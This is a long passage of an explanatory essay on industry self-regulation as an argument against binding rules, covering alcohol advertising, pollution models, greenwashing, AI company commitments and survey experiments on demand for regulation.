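# The "already handling it" argument in technology policy and its record

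## What the argument claims and how to test it

The already-handling-it argument is the claim that a binding rule is unnecessary or premature, or should be milder, because firms already control the problem voluntarily. Industries make it when lawmakers propose to regulate them. They usually base it on a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise to do something no law requires, or on a voluntary code, which is a written set of commitments that several firms sign, with or without outside monitoring. Many also cite their own figures to show that the safeguards work.

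In 1995 the six investment banks that handled over 90% of the derivatives business agreed to report their trades to US regulators, hoping to prevent or delay legislation by Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). In September 2026 six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that made self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Much of AI policy worldwide also relies on self-regulation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists, among other examples, a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code and the promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

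Malhotra (2019), of Stanford's business school, explains that a firm that visibly tackles a problem gives citizens, activists and politicians a reason to think strict rules are not worth the trouble. One of his examples is JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to head off a ban on all flavours, including mint and menthol. A firm can act out of self-interest and still fix the problem, so lawmakers need to judge the argument by something other than the firm's motive.

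### The premises and the five tests

Public-health researchers have studied the argument closely because alcohol and food companies put it in writing when governments consult them. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* (Savell, Fooks and Gilmore, 2015) reviewed 17 papers and found that the industry opposed regulation mainly by claiming that its members are responsible and that self-regulation works. *Non-communicable disease governance in the era of the sustainable development goals* records that food industry associations called self-regulation "cost-effective", "measurable" and "flexible" in World Health Organization consultations.

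The most detailed count comes from Australia, where a government health agency reviewed the rules on alcohol advertising in 2012 and invited comments. In *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*, Martino, Miller and colleagues (2017) coded eight submissions from alcohol producers, retailers and their associations. All eight described the existing self-regulation as satisfactory. The researchers refuse to call such statements arguments, because they define an argument as a connected series of propositions and these were mostly bare assertions. Their judgment is hardly neutral, since they started from the assumption that industry framing serves profit, but it usefully shows what the industry's case lacks. Someone who wants to be fair to the industry can supply the five missing propositions, each of which can be tested.

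| Premise | Test | Question to put to a case |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is in place | Existence | Did the firms do what they said they had done? |
| It works | Effect | Did the harm fall, by a measure the firms do not control? |
| It reaches the firms and hazards that matter | Coverage | What share of the relevant firms and hazards did it reach? |
| It will last without a law | Durability | Did it survive a change in public attention, management or market conditions? |
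| A law would add little | What a law would have added | Which firms, duties, penalties or information would a statute have brought in? |

The Australian scheme did much better on some of these tests than on others. It plainly passed the existence test, as the industry said, because it had a written code, a service that checked advertisements before publication and a panel that ruled on complaints. The dispute was about the other tests. As evidence of effect, the wine producers' federation pointed to the small percentage of advertisements that drew complaints. But a complaint count measures how many people objected strongly enough to write in, and the health agency was worried about how much alcohol advertising children saw. Coverage was thin, since the scheme dealt with the content of advertisements but not their placement, sports sponsorship fell outside the rules, and an exemption let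 alcohol advertisements run during live sports broadcasts. A law could have added limits on placement and penalties for breaches, neither of which the scheme had.

A scheme can do well at covering firms while neglecting hazards, or cover the hazards but miss many of the firms. JUUL's restriction, for example, left mint and menthol flavors on sale. A code that every large company signs may still miss the small ones that cause most of the trouble. In experiments by Malhotra and two colleagues, the share of companies taking part reduced support for regulation more than how much each company did. An industry therefore has some reason to prefer a scheme with many members and weak requirements to a stricter one with fewer members.

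Durability is the hardest to judge when lawmakers have to decide, because the evidence does not exist yet. Firms often adopt safeguards under regulatory threat, when they believe a binding rule may follow if they do not act, and they may drop those safeguards once the threat fades. Leão (2025) recounts in *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* that Meta hired outside fact-checkers and put warnings on posts in 2020 and 2021, then announced in 2025 that it would end the outside checks and leave the judgement to users. The programme existed in 2021, but a lawmaker who relied on it then would have been wrong about its durability.

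A new law would have added less where an existing law already covered the harm. The AI policy writer Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites a consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 robocall statute that was not written with AI in mind. The failure of a voluntary scheme also doesn't prove that a statute would have done better, since legislatures sometimes write bad rules and agencies sometimes fail to enforce good ones.

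In its full form, the argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent should give the whole argument about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not really independent, since a company that takes a problem seriously tends to do well on several tests together. Still, evidence for a single premise, usually existence, supports the full argument much less than companies tend to suggest.

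### Stopping, delaying and shaping a law

How much an industry has to prove depends on what it wants. To stop a law outright, it must prove every premise, including durability, because the safeguard must serve the law's purpose indefinitely. The Australian alcohol submissions had this aim, as did the drinks industry's case against a sugar tax in South Africa. *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* reports that companies there promoted self-regulation and their existing voluntary actions in place of the tax.

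A case for delay is easier to make, because the safeguard only has to hold while lawmakers wait. But the wait should produce something, such as trial results or a review on a fixed date. Without a date, a request for delay is hard to tell from a refusal. In the South African case, companies also asked parliament to wait for more evidence and said that the public had had too little say.

An industry may also concede that voluntary action is not enough, but use its voluntary measures to shape a law that copies current practice. Large online platforms came close to doing this in New Zealand. They had signed a voluntary code on online safety, but when the government consulted on new content rules, none argued that self-regulation was sufficient. All agreed that the existing system was outdated, and they asked for a code built around objectives, as Scoop's *Big tech companies were open to online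 safety regulation* describes. Such a code can leave the choice of methods largely to the companies.

Writing an existing voluntary practice into law has merits. Firms already know how to comply, and even a statute that copied a voluntary code word for word would bind companies that never signed it and prevent signatories from abandoning it. The risk is that the law fixes the level of protection at whatever firms had found convenient, so a lawmaker who sees near-universal industry support should check how much the bill would change current practice.

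### Two arguments that travel with it

Companies seldom rely on the already-handling-it argument alone. All eight Australian submissions also said the evidence for new rules was insufficient, and six warned of unintended harm such as job losses or higher barriers for new competitors. AI companies have combined arguments in a similar way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes them asking the US government for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, citing rivalry between nations as the reason.

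The claim that regulation harms innovation is about the burden a rule imposes, and it could be true even of an industry with no safeguards. It is also in tension with the claim that firms are already handling the problem. If firms already do what a law would require, complying should cost them little beyond paperwork, so a forecast of heavy costs suggests that the law goes well beyond current practice.

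People who say it is too early to regulate are claiming that nobody yet understands the harm or the remedy well enough to write a good rule. This, too, is in some tension with the argument that firms are already handling the problem, because a company that considers a problem too poorly understood to regulate will have trouble showing that it has solved it. Five of the Australian submissions called for more research on whether advertising increases drinking, and all five were among the eight that described the advertising code as satisfactory. Either neighbouring argument may be sound in a given case, but each needs its own evidence, and accepting one does not commit a lawmaker to the view that the firms have the problem under control.

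### How a true figure can mislead

Much of the evidence on how well safeguards work consists of self-reported results, which are figures that the firm itself defines, collects and publishes. Such a figure can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a hypothetical platform might host 10,000 harmful posts in a year and remove 500 of them, including 480 that its software found before any user reported them. The platform could truthfully report "96% found proactively" (480 ÷ 500), even though it removed only 5% of the harmful posts (500 ÷ 10,000) and left the other 9,500 up.

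The two percentages have different denominators. The 96% is a share of the posts the platform removed, not of all the harmful posts it hosted, so it can rise even as the platform removes a smaller share of harmful posts. Suppose the following year the platform hosts 20,000 harmful posts and removes 600, and its software found 588 of those first. The proactive rate rises to 98%, the share removed drops to 3%, and 19,400 posts remain. Or suppose the platform had ignored its users' reports in the first year. It would have removed only the 480 posts its software found, and its proactive rate would have been 100%.

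The 5% figure may also understate the harm the platform prevented, if the 500 removed posts were the ones about to reach a large audience. Checking this requires an outside measure, meaning a figure on the same safeguard that comes from a regulator, auditor, researcher or court and that the firm does not control. A researcher could draw a random sample of posts as they go up, judge which are harmful, and then count how many of those the platform takes down and how many people view them before removal. The obstacle is access to data. Leão notes that social media companies strictly limit researchers' access to their key metrics and forbid automated collection of data from their sites.

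### The case for voluntary action and the standing objection

Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, set out the official case for self-regulation in a speech to antitrust lawyers, *Self Regulation and Antitrust* (1998). He argued that it is often "more prompt, flexible, and effective than government regulation", that an industry can draw on its experience in matters that governments struggle to define with clear rules, and that public agencies have limited staff and money. *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, in The Regulatory Review, adds that if the problem gets solved, it is hard to see why anyone should mind whether a private or a public body solved it.

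Wildeford gives the best version of the argument as applied to a new technology. Anticipatory rules are difficult to write, and mistakes have serious consequences. His example is the US law on environmental review, whose full impact statements sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects that its drafters would presumably have welcomed. Voluntary practice lets firms find out what is workable before a legislature makes it compulsory. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and those practices later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. A voluntary practice can also acquire some legal force before any statute passes. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so omitting a safeguard that has become common in an industry can count against a firm.

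Pitofsky's model of success was the American advertising industry, which set up a body in 1971 to investigate complaints about misleading advertisements. By 1998 it had handled more than 3,500 cases, and in a clear majority the advertiser withdrew or changed the advertisement. The body published its decisions and often referred advertisers who refused to comply to the Federal Trade Commission, which could take enforcement action. Because the scheme worked alongside a law against deceptive advertising, its record is evidence for voluntary action backed by a law, and much weaker evidence for voluntary action in place of one.

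Critics object that under a purely voluntary arrangement, the firm chooses the measure and can stop whenever it likes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this point about the leading AI companies, which design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. No institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a product. The paper rates these commitments as failing on four of six criteria and strained on the other two. The ratings assess institutional design, and a badly designed arrangement does not always produce bad results.

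Google's history partly supports the objection. Wildeford recounts that in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, the company announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, in which case it shows the flexibility that defenders of voluntary action value. He worries more that competition will weaken safety practices. Every company might be better off if all of them kept strong practices, but one that neglects safety can move faster and spend less, and the others then feel pressure to follow.

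The objection has hardly changed since AI companies began making public promises. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), writing as head of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that without penalties or a watchdog such promises amounted to a "handshake agreement". In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but argued that the companies still decide how far those commitments go. The groups asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

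Some of this can be fixed without a statute. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an effective scheme needs above all a direct way to punish members who break its rules. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) calls for standards, independent evaluation and a way to check conduct against stated commitments, though the organisation has an interest in the answer because it runs self-regulation schemes, including the advertising one. Pitofsky also conceded that purely voluntary regimes may not protect consumers. He noted that courts look harder for antitrust violations when competitors jointly enforce a standard than when they only agree on one. An industry that enforces its code therefore takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by leaving the code unenforced.

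### Why a list of cases cannot give a failure rate

Counting how often voluntary schemes have failed would not settle the matter, because failures are better documented than successes. When a scheme fails badly, legislatures hold inquiries and courts force companies to hand over documents, but hardly anyone writes about harm that a scheme prevented. Researchers also tend to study industries whose documents are available. Savell and colleagues note that litigation released millions of internal tobacco industry documents, and that academics have since published more than 850 peer-reviewed papers on the industry's political activity. There has been no comparable release for the alcohol industry, and much less is known about its political activity.

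The distortion can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 voluntary schemes fail, and 15 of those failures lead to an inquiry, while only four of the 80 successes attract a case study. A reader who collects all 19 accounts will put the failure rate at 79%, when the true rate is 20%. The bias can also make failures look rarer than they are. Where the firm holds the only figures, a failure can pass for a success, as it would on the invented platform if no outsider learned of the 9,500 posts. Nobody can correct the count without knowing how many failures are hidden.

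Cases are better evidence on the narrower question of what conditions allow voluntary action to work. An Australian government taskforce took that view when it commissioned its own case studies. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances* explains that they were meant to identify the market conditions that influence self-regulation, not to sort industries into successes and failures. A single well-documented case can also establish whether a particular promise was kept. To estimate anything closer to a rate, researchers have to choose their firms before they know the outcomes, then count the uneventful cases along with the scandals.

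## Why firms restrain themselves to head off a law: the economic model

Cutting pollution that no law forbids usually costs money. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), in the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Thomas Lyon argues that firms benefit from such voluntary action mainly because it lets them influence regulation. He sees some merit in two other explanations, that cleaner production saves firms more than it costs and that customers will pay extra for clean goods, but considers both minor. He describes how an environmental group worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37%, which saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted.

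He had already helped turn this idea into a formal model. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) opens with a quotation from a news report on the 1995 derivatives agreement, but it develops the theory for pollution. The Journal of Law and Economics published the paper in 2000.

### The three stages

In the model, identical firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees the cut and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning has a fixed cost, because people must learn what the pollution does to them, find allies and agree on what to ask for. Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organising cost at zero, since firms are few and can easily work out what a rule would cost them. If the public campaigns, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the outcome determines how much more pollution the law makes firms cut. Finally, the firms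 compete in the market, with costs that depend on their total cut in pollution, voluntary plus mandatory.

Once firms have voluntarily cut pollution, people will spend less on pushing for further cuts because their air is already cleaner. Firms will spend more on resisting, because each further cut costs them more than the last. Any law that follows therefore adds less abatement than it otherwise would. In the case Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on, though, mandatory abatement falls by less than voluntary abatement rises, so the total still increases.

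### A worked example

Suppose the public values each unit of abatement at 10 and must spend 25 to organise for a law. With no voluntary action, the law would require 6 units. Each voluntary unit reduces that requirement by 0.6, so it adds 0.4 to the total. If the public organises, total abatement is therefore 6 + 0.4v units, where v is the voluntary level.

If the public stays out, it gets 10v. If it fights, it gets 10 × (6 + 0.4v) − 25, or 35 + 4v. It stays out when 10v ≥ 35 + 4v, so firms forestall the law once v reaches about 5.8. At that level a fight would still raise total abatement to 8.3 units, but the extra 2.5 units would be worth 25, equal to the cost of organising.

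| Cost of organising | Voluntary units needed to keep the public out | Value to the public if it stays out | Value of fighting firms that had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7.0 | 70 | 42 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 58 | 35 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 17 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm and the available law are the same in every row. The firms' effort falls from 7 units to zero only because campaigning gets more expensive. In this model, the amount of voluntary action depends on the regulatory threat, so a lawmaker can't infer from it that the firms have done enough. A lack of public protest doesn't show that people are content, either. At an organising cost of 60 or more, they put up with the pollution because fighting it isn't worth the expense.

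Suppose also that firms would rather fight a law than voluntarily cut more than 7 units. At an organising cost of 17, the public would demand at least about 7.2 units, so the firms would make no voluntary cuts and fight the law in the legislature. The public would end up with 43 (60 − 17), compared with 70 if organising had cost 18. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of subsidising consumer campaigns, because easier campaigning can lead firms to abandon voluntary action. They also accept that a subsidy can have the opposite effect where the public was too disorganised to pose a threat.

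### Who gains, and on what conditions

In this model, when firms forestall a law, both they and the public do better than they would have if the firms had taken no voluntary action and a law had been imposed. The firms must gain, or they would not have acted. The public gains because voluntary action also improves what it could get by pushing for a law. If it still prefers to stay out, it must be getting more than it would have by pushing for a law when firms had done nothing. At an organising cost of 25, the public gets 58 instead of 35.

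This is a serious argument in favour of voluntary action, but it counts the money saved on campaigning as part of the gain. At an organising cost of 50, the public gets 1.7 units of abatement instead of the 6 a law would have brought, and is better off only because the campaign would have used up 50 of the 60 that the law was worth. The outcome of the political fight is also a low standard for judging voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues show that the fight produces less abatement than would be best for society, partly because each member of a large public is tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

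The timing of the offer also matters, because the public may have paid much of its organising cost by the time a bill is under discussion. Money already spent should not affect the decision. If the public in the example had spent its 25 and could still obtain the law, staying out would be better only if 10v ≥ 60 + 4v, which requires 10 voluntary units. An offer of 5.8 units, which was enough to prevent a campaign, is too small to justify abandoning one that is nearly finished.

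Above all, the result requires voluntary action to be binding and visible. Maxwell and colleagues say that a technology that does not bind has no commitment value. Their examples of binding action are a firm that builds lower emissions into its production process and one that sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. The public must be able to observe total emissions, as people can with a city's air quality, but need not see what each firm emits. The welfare proof also requires that one side's lobbying not greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works.

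Now suppose the firms claim 5.8 units but deliver 2. The public believes them, stays out and gets 20. It would have got 35 by fighting firms that had done nothing, and 43 by fighting firms that had delivered the 2 units. The break-even point is 3.5 units, or 60% of what the firms promised. If they deliver less than that, the public would have been better off without the promise. If they deliver between 3.5 and 5.8 units, they have broken their promise, but the public still does better than it would have by fighting firms that had done nothing.

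Lyon argues in Regulation that the public is unlikely to be harmed, because citizens who find voluntary action insufficient can still use the political resources they saved. This safeguard works if they notice the shortfall and can organise as easily as before. It is weaker where only the firms have the figures, or where the public has lost interest. The order of events is also often less favourable than in the model, where firms make their cuts before the public decides. In practice, a legislature may drop a bill in return for a promise, which the firms then have to keep after the threat of regulation has gone.

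Each firm would like its rivals to pay for forestalling a law, so firms acting separately will forestall one in fewer circumstances than firms acting together. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors coordinate on pollution cuts. But such coordination may carry the antitrust risk that Pitofsky described for industries that enforce their own codes.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, challenge the welfare result by adding a regulator who must work to get a law passed and can negotiate with the firm first. If the ideal law is worth 100 to society and the firm's early action is worth 40, the law would add only 60, so the regulator pushes less hard for it. The firm can then bargain for a weaker agreement. In their model, self-regulation raises welfare when legislation is the regulator's only tool, but lowers it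 when a negotiated agreement follows. However, if the regulator's effort changes the law's strictness but not its chance of passing, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

### The test on toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to act voluntarily, using American data on 17 toxic chemicals. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule limited them. If the theory is right, firms should have polluted less in states where the public was better able to organise. The researchers measured this ability by membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a share of each state's population. They compared it with toxic releases per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of the pollution.

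States with more members did have lower releases. Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average, a result significant at the 5% level. But the cause may run the other way, since people who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states. The researchers therefore used membership figures predicted from factors such as education and voting. This helps only if those factors affect pollution through membership alone, which is doubtful, since a state with many graduates may also have newer factories.

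The estimates also explain differences between states better than they explain the 40% fall. After accounting for membership and the other factors in the analysis, the release rate still dropped each year by about 9% of its average. The most obvious possible cause of this nationwide decline is a 1986 federal disclosure law that required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The government published the first figures, which covered 1987, in June 1989.

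Maxwell and colleagues argue that disclosure increases the threat of regulation because published figures make it easier for people to learn about pollution and organise. But disclosure could also have reduced emissions through embarrassment or the stock market. They cite one study that found reporting firms' stock fell on the day the figures came out, and another that found the firms with the largest falls later cut emissions more than their industry peers. Managers who feared their shareholders would have behaved much like managers who feared a new law. Nobody collected the data before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't test the effect of disclosure directly.

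Two further pieces of evidence fit the theory without proving it. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Firms may have taken the request as a hint of future regulation, but they may also have found these 17 easier to cut, and critics accused the agency of overstating the programme's results. The second piece of evidence is Montana, the only state where the release rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that campaigning was still too costly there, as a copper company had dominated the state for decades. Their explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and rests on a single state.

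The episode is good evidence that firms can make large cuts without a law ordering them to, but much weaker evidence that they would have done so with no law at all, because a statute forced them to publish the figures. Companies did the reporting themselves, but Congress decided what they had to report, and they could not stop when the numbers looked bad.

### When a promise does not bind

The model requires the commitment to be binding, and few voluntary agreements are. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) starts from the observation that a regulator usually has no legal means of enforcing such agreements. The only punishment for breaking one is for the regulator to go back to the legislature for the law that the agreement was meant to avoid.

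A firm then keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the later law would, including compliance and lobbying, after discounting for the delay. Suppose the law would cost a firm 100 in total. A patient firm that treats a cost of 100 in the next period as equal to 90 today will keep promises that cost up to 90, while an impatient firm that treats it as equal to 50 will keep only those that cost up to 50. Signing is poor evidence that a firm intends to comply, because both firms are willing to sign almost anything. The patient firm, for example, would sign a promise costing 95, break it and face the law later, because that is still better than facing the law now.

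Lobbying for a weaker law makes it easier for an agreement to improve on the law, but it also reduces the firm's punishment for breaking the agreement. If lobbying brought the total cost of the law down to 40, even the patient firm would keep only promises costing up to 36. Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), the published version of the model, concludes that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. An agreement may then be the better choice because the available law is so poor.

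In this model, a lawmaker should believe a non-binding promise when keeping it would cost the firm little compared with the law that would follow if the firm broke it, and when that law could pass soon. A firm worried about surviving the next year deserves less trust than a secure firm making the same promise. If the legislature needs a decade to pass a law, it should expect little from either firm's promise.

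### When firms disclose only the good news

Firms' reports can mislead even if nobody lies. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) defines the term as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance while withholding the bad. One of its examples is a US government programme that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gases project by project. From 1995 to 2003, participating utilities reported reductions even though their actual emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme cut theirs.

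In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know the results, and can withhold them but cannot invent them. An activist sometimes audits a firm that reports one success and nothing else, and punishes the firm if it has hidden a failure. Without this punishment, a firm that knows of one success and one failure always reports only the success.

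When the expected penalty is moderate, a firm's behaviour depends on its reputation. A firm that everyone expects to do badly discloses both its success and its failure, because people expected the failure but not the success. A firm with an excellent reputation discloses neither, because a success would add little to its reputation and a failure would hurt it. Firms in the middle are the most likely to greenwash. Greenwashing stops once the expected penalty is at least as large as the most a firm could gain by hiding a failure. For example, if that gain is 10, a 50% chance of losing 20 is enough to deter the firm.

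Harsher penalties push firms with poor reputations towards full disclosure, but they also lead some good firms that are unsure of their own results to stop reporting anything. Better internal measurement counteracts this, because outsiders who know that a firm measures all its environmental effects will suspect it of hiding something if it stays silent. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, which track these effects, even if the systems do not themselves reduce pollution.

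A favourable figure is therefore more trustworthy when an outsider could discover what the firm left out and penalise the firm for it. It is also more trustworthy when it covers everything the firm does, as a figure for total emissions would have done for the utilities. Silence is harder to interpret because both good and bad firms can stay silent.

### When a firm wants the law

All these models assume that firms would rather avoid regulation, but Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, considers a firm that wants more of it. Two firms compete, and one can use a clean technology more cheaply than the other. The government doesn't know how expensive the technology is and, without more information, would leave the industry alone. If the efficient firm adopts the technology early, it gives the government evidence that the cost is low. The government may then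 require both firms to use it, which hurts the rival more than the efficient firm.

Adopting the technology before the rule arrives is better evidence that it is cheap than an announcement would be. The efficient firm profits from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so it would call the technology cheap in either case. Early adoption costs the firm money, and costs it more if the technology is expensive. The signal is still imperfect, and Denicolò shows that a firm may sometimes go beyond the law even when a tougher rule would be bad for society.

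DuPont's handling of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, fits this pattern. A 1987 international agreement called for halving CFC production by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage emerged in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. In 1990, governments tightened the agreement to require a full phase-out by 2000. Lyon notes in *Regulation* that DuPont had a large lead in producing substitutes and gained the most from the change. He contrasts this with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's joint programme, which aimed partly to forestall regulation.

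The two theories predict different responses to a proposed law. An industry that acts together to forestall a law will cite its voluntary measures as a reason not to pass one, whereas a firm that is signalling will welcome the law. A company that has spent its own money on a safeguard and asks lawmakers to codify it gives them fairly good evidence that the safeguard is affordable, at least for that company. Lawmakers should still look at the terms it wants. An Alcoa executive describing the company's decision to testify for mandatory climate legislation stressed that the law should take past progress into account when allocating emission permits. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level.

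## Experiments on whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation

In the economic model, voluntary action forestalls a law because people who see the action have less reason to campaign for the law. Researchers can test this effect directly by describing a voluntary measure to people and asking whether they still want the law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports such tests on environmental activists, ordinary voters and government officials in the United States.

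The activists came from two sources. The Audubon Society, a conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers in late 2013, and 2,374 of them completed the survey. The other 1,722 activists had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. A survey company supplied 1,708 adults, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. The 923 officials, who took part in 2015, ranged from mayors and council members to legislative staff.

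### What the participants read

The researchers wrote questions about six possible rules, and each person answered two or three of them. Five of the rules would have banned bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, a class of insecticides that may kill bees, plastic food containers, and wind turbines in areas where birds might be at risk. The sixth would have required all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Each question gave one argument for the rule and one against it.

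Participants first said whether they supported the rule. They then read a scenario in which companies acted voluntarily, and answered again. In one such scenario, all tuna fishing companies agreed to stay out of either 20% or 40% of the waters where bluefin live, depending on the participant. Participants then read a second scenario in which only half the companies took the same measure. Half of the participants saw the two scenarios in the opposite order.

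The researchers converted answers from a seven-point scale to a score from 0 to 100, so one step is worth about 17 points. The table shows how far average support fell, counting only the first scenario each person read.

| Group | All companies, stronger measure | All companies, weaker measure | Half the companies, stronger measure | Half the companies, weaker measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
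| Petition signers | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Government officials | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Support also fell substantially among the general public, and again fell further when all companies took part. But the public, unlike the activists, did not distinguish between stronger and weaker measures. The results were similar when the researchers counted supporters of each rule instead of averaging scores, so some people stopped supporting the rules altogether.

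If wind power companies really cut bird deaths by 60%, a ban would achieve less, and it is reasonable to want it less. The results therefore don't show that companies fooled anyone. The scenarios also asked participants to suppose that companies would keep their agreements, so the experiments did not test whether such programmes work. A programme that existed only on paper could have produced the same answers if people believed in it.

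Participants' weak response to how much companies did is harder to defend. In one version of the wind question, all companies cut bird deaths by 25%. In another, half the companies cut them by 60%, which would reduce total deaths by 30% if the companies were of equal size. Yet across the six issues, Audubon affiliates' support for regulation fell by 15 points when all companies took the weaker measure and by only 6 when half took the stronger one. Participants may have thought that an agreement with no holdouts would last longer, but the questions did not ask about that.

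Some of the measures were also modest compared with the rule. The weaker car pledge was for 40 miles per gallon, when federal rules already required an average of 38 to 39 across cars and light trucks. Food companies offered to label genetically modified products, which would have left them all on sale.

### The last few companies

In 2016 the researchers surveyed another 608 officials to see how many companies an industry needs. They asked about four of the issues and set participation at one of five levels. These are the falls in support after the first scenario each official read:

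| Share of companies taking part | Fall in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 55% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 95% | 8 |
| 100% | 14 |

Support for regulation fell by 4 more points when participation rose from half the companies to 95%, and by another 6 when it reached 100%. On all four issues support fell most at full participation, although for plastic packaging the difference between 95% and 100% was only one point.

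In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the abstract of the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The later wording fits the figures better, since support also fell a little when fewer companies joined.

One firm that refuses to join can deprive the others of a large part of the political benefit, so it can demand weaker terms for everyone. If the public barely notices the weaker terms, the others have little reason to refuse. A lawmaker who hears that the whole industry has signed a code should therefore ask what the last firms to sign were promised.

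The design may exaggerate the importance of full participation because the order of the scenarios affected responses. Audubon affiliates who had just read about all companies taking part barely changed their support when they then read about half taking part, whereas those who read about half first lowered their support by 3 to 6 points. The tables avoid this problem by leaving out the second scenario, but people had also answered earlier questions on other issues. On the first issue that officials saw in the 2015 survey, support fell by about 9 points with all companies and 4 with half, a smaller gap than in the full results. On the first issue in the 2016 survey, the gap was still wide, with drops of 15 points for all companies and 5 for half.

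Malhotra and colleagues also checked whether asking people the same question repeatedly had led them to change their answers. In 2018 they put the tuna and insecticide questions to about 4,000 online participants, some of whom answered only once, after reading either a scenario or no scenario. The estimated effects were about the same.

The officials are the group closest to lawmaking but the weakest sample. Only 9% of those invited in 2015 completed the survey, and 6% in 2016. More than three quarters of respondents in each year worked in local government, which does not vote on a national tuna ban. Federal officials made up 11% of the first sample, or about 100 people, and 6% of the second, or fewer than 40.

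### When a company's change may increase support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered the opposite possibility, that a company's change in practices may alert people to a problem that needs a law instead of reassuring them that the private sector is handling it. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, uses the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Its customers might then see less need for a ban on cages, or they might become more willing to support one.

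In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announced changes to corporate practices can increase support for legislation, and that the effects differ by people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators who want to pass a law could cite companies' endorsements in public information campaigns. This suggestion nearly reverses the already-handling-it argument, because it treats a company's voluntary action as a reason to pass the law.

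*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), by a third American team, found no shift in the direction that Malhotra and colleagues reported. The study used a representative sample and a scenario based on companies' real environmental, social and governance (ESG) efforts and real bills. It found "no support for crowding out", according to a Queen's University announcement of a talk on the study. A null result can't exclude a small effect, but the realistic material makes the finding relevant to how people respond outside an experiment.

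### What happens when someone accuses the companies of greenwashing

Lyon relied on the public's continued ability to push for a law as a safeguard, but this works only if people change their minds when they learn that voluntary action has fallen short. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019.

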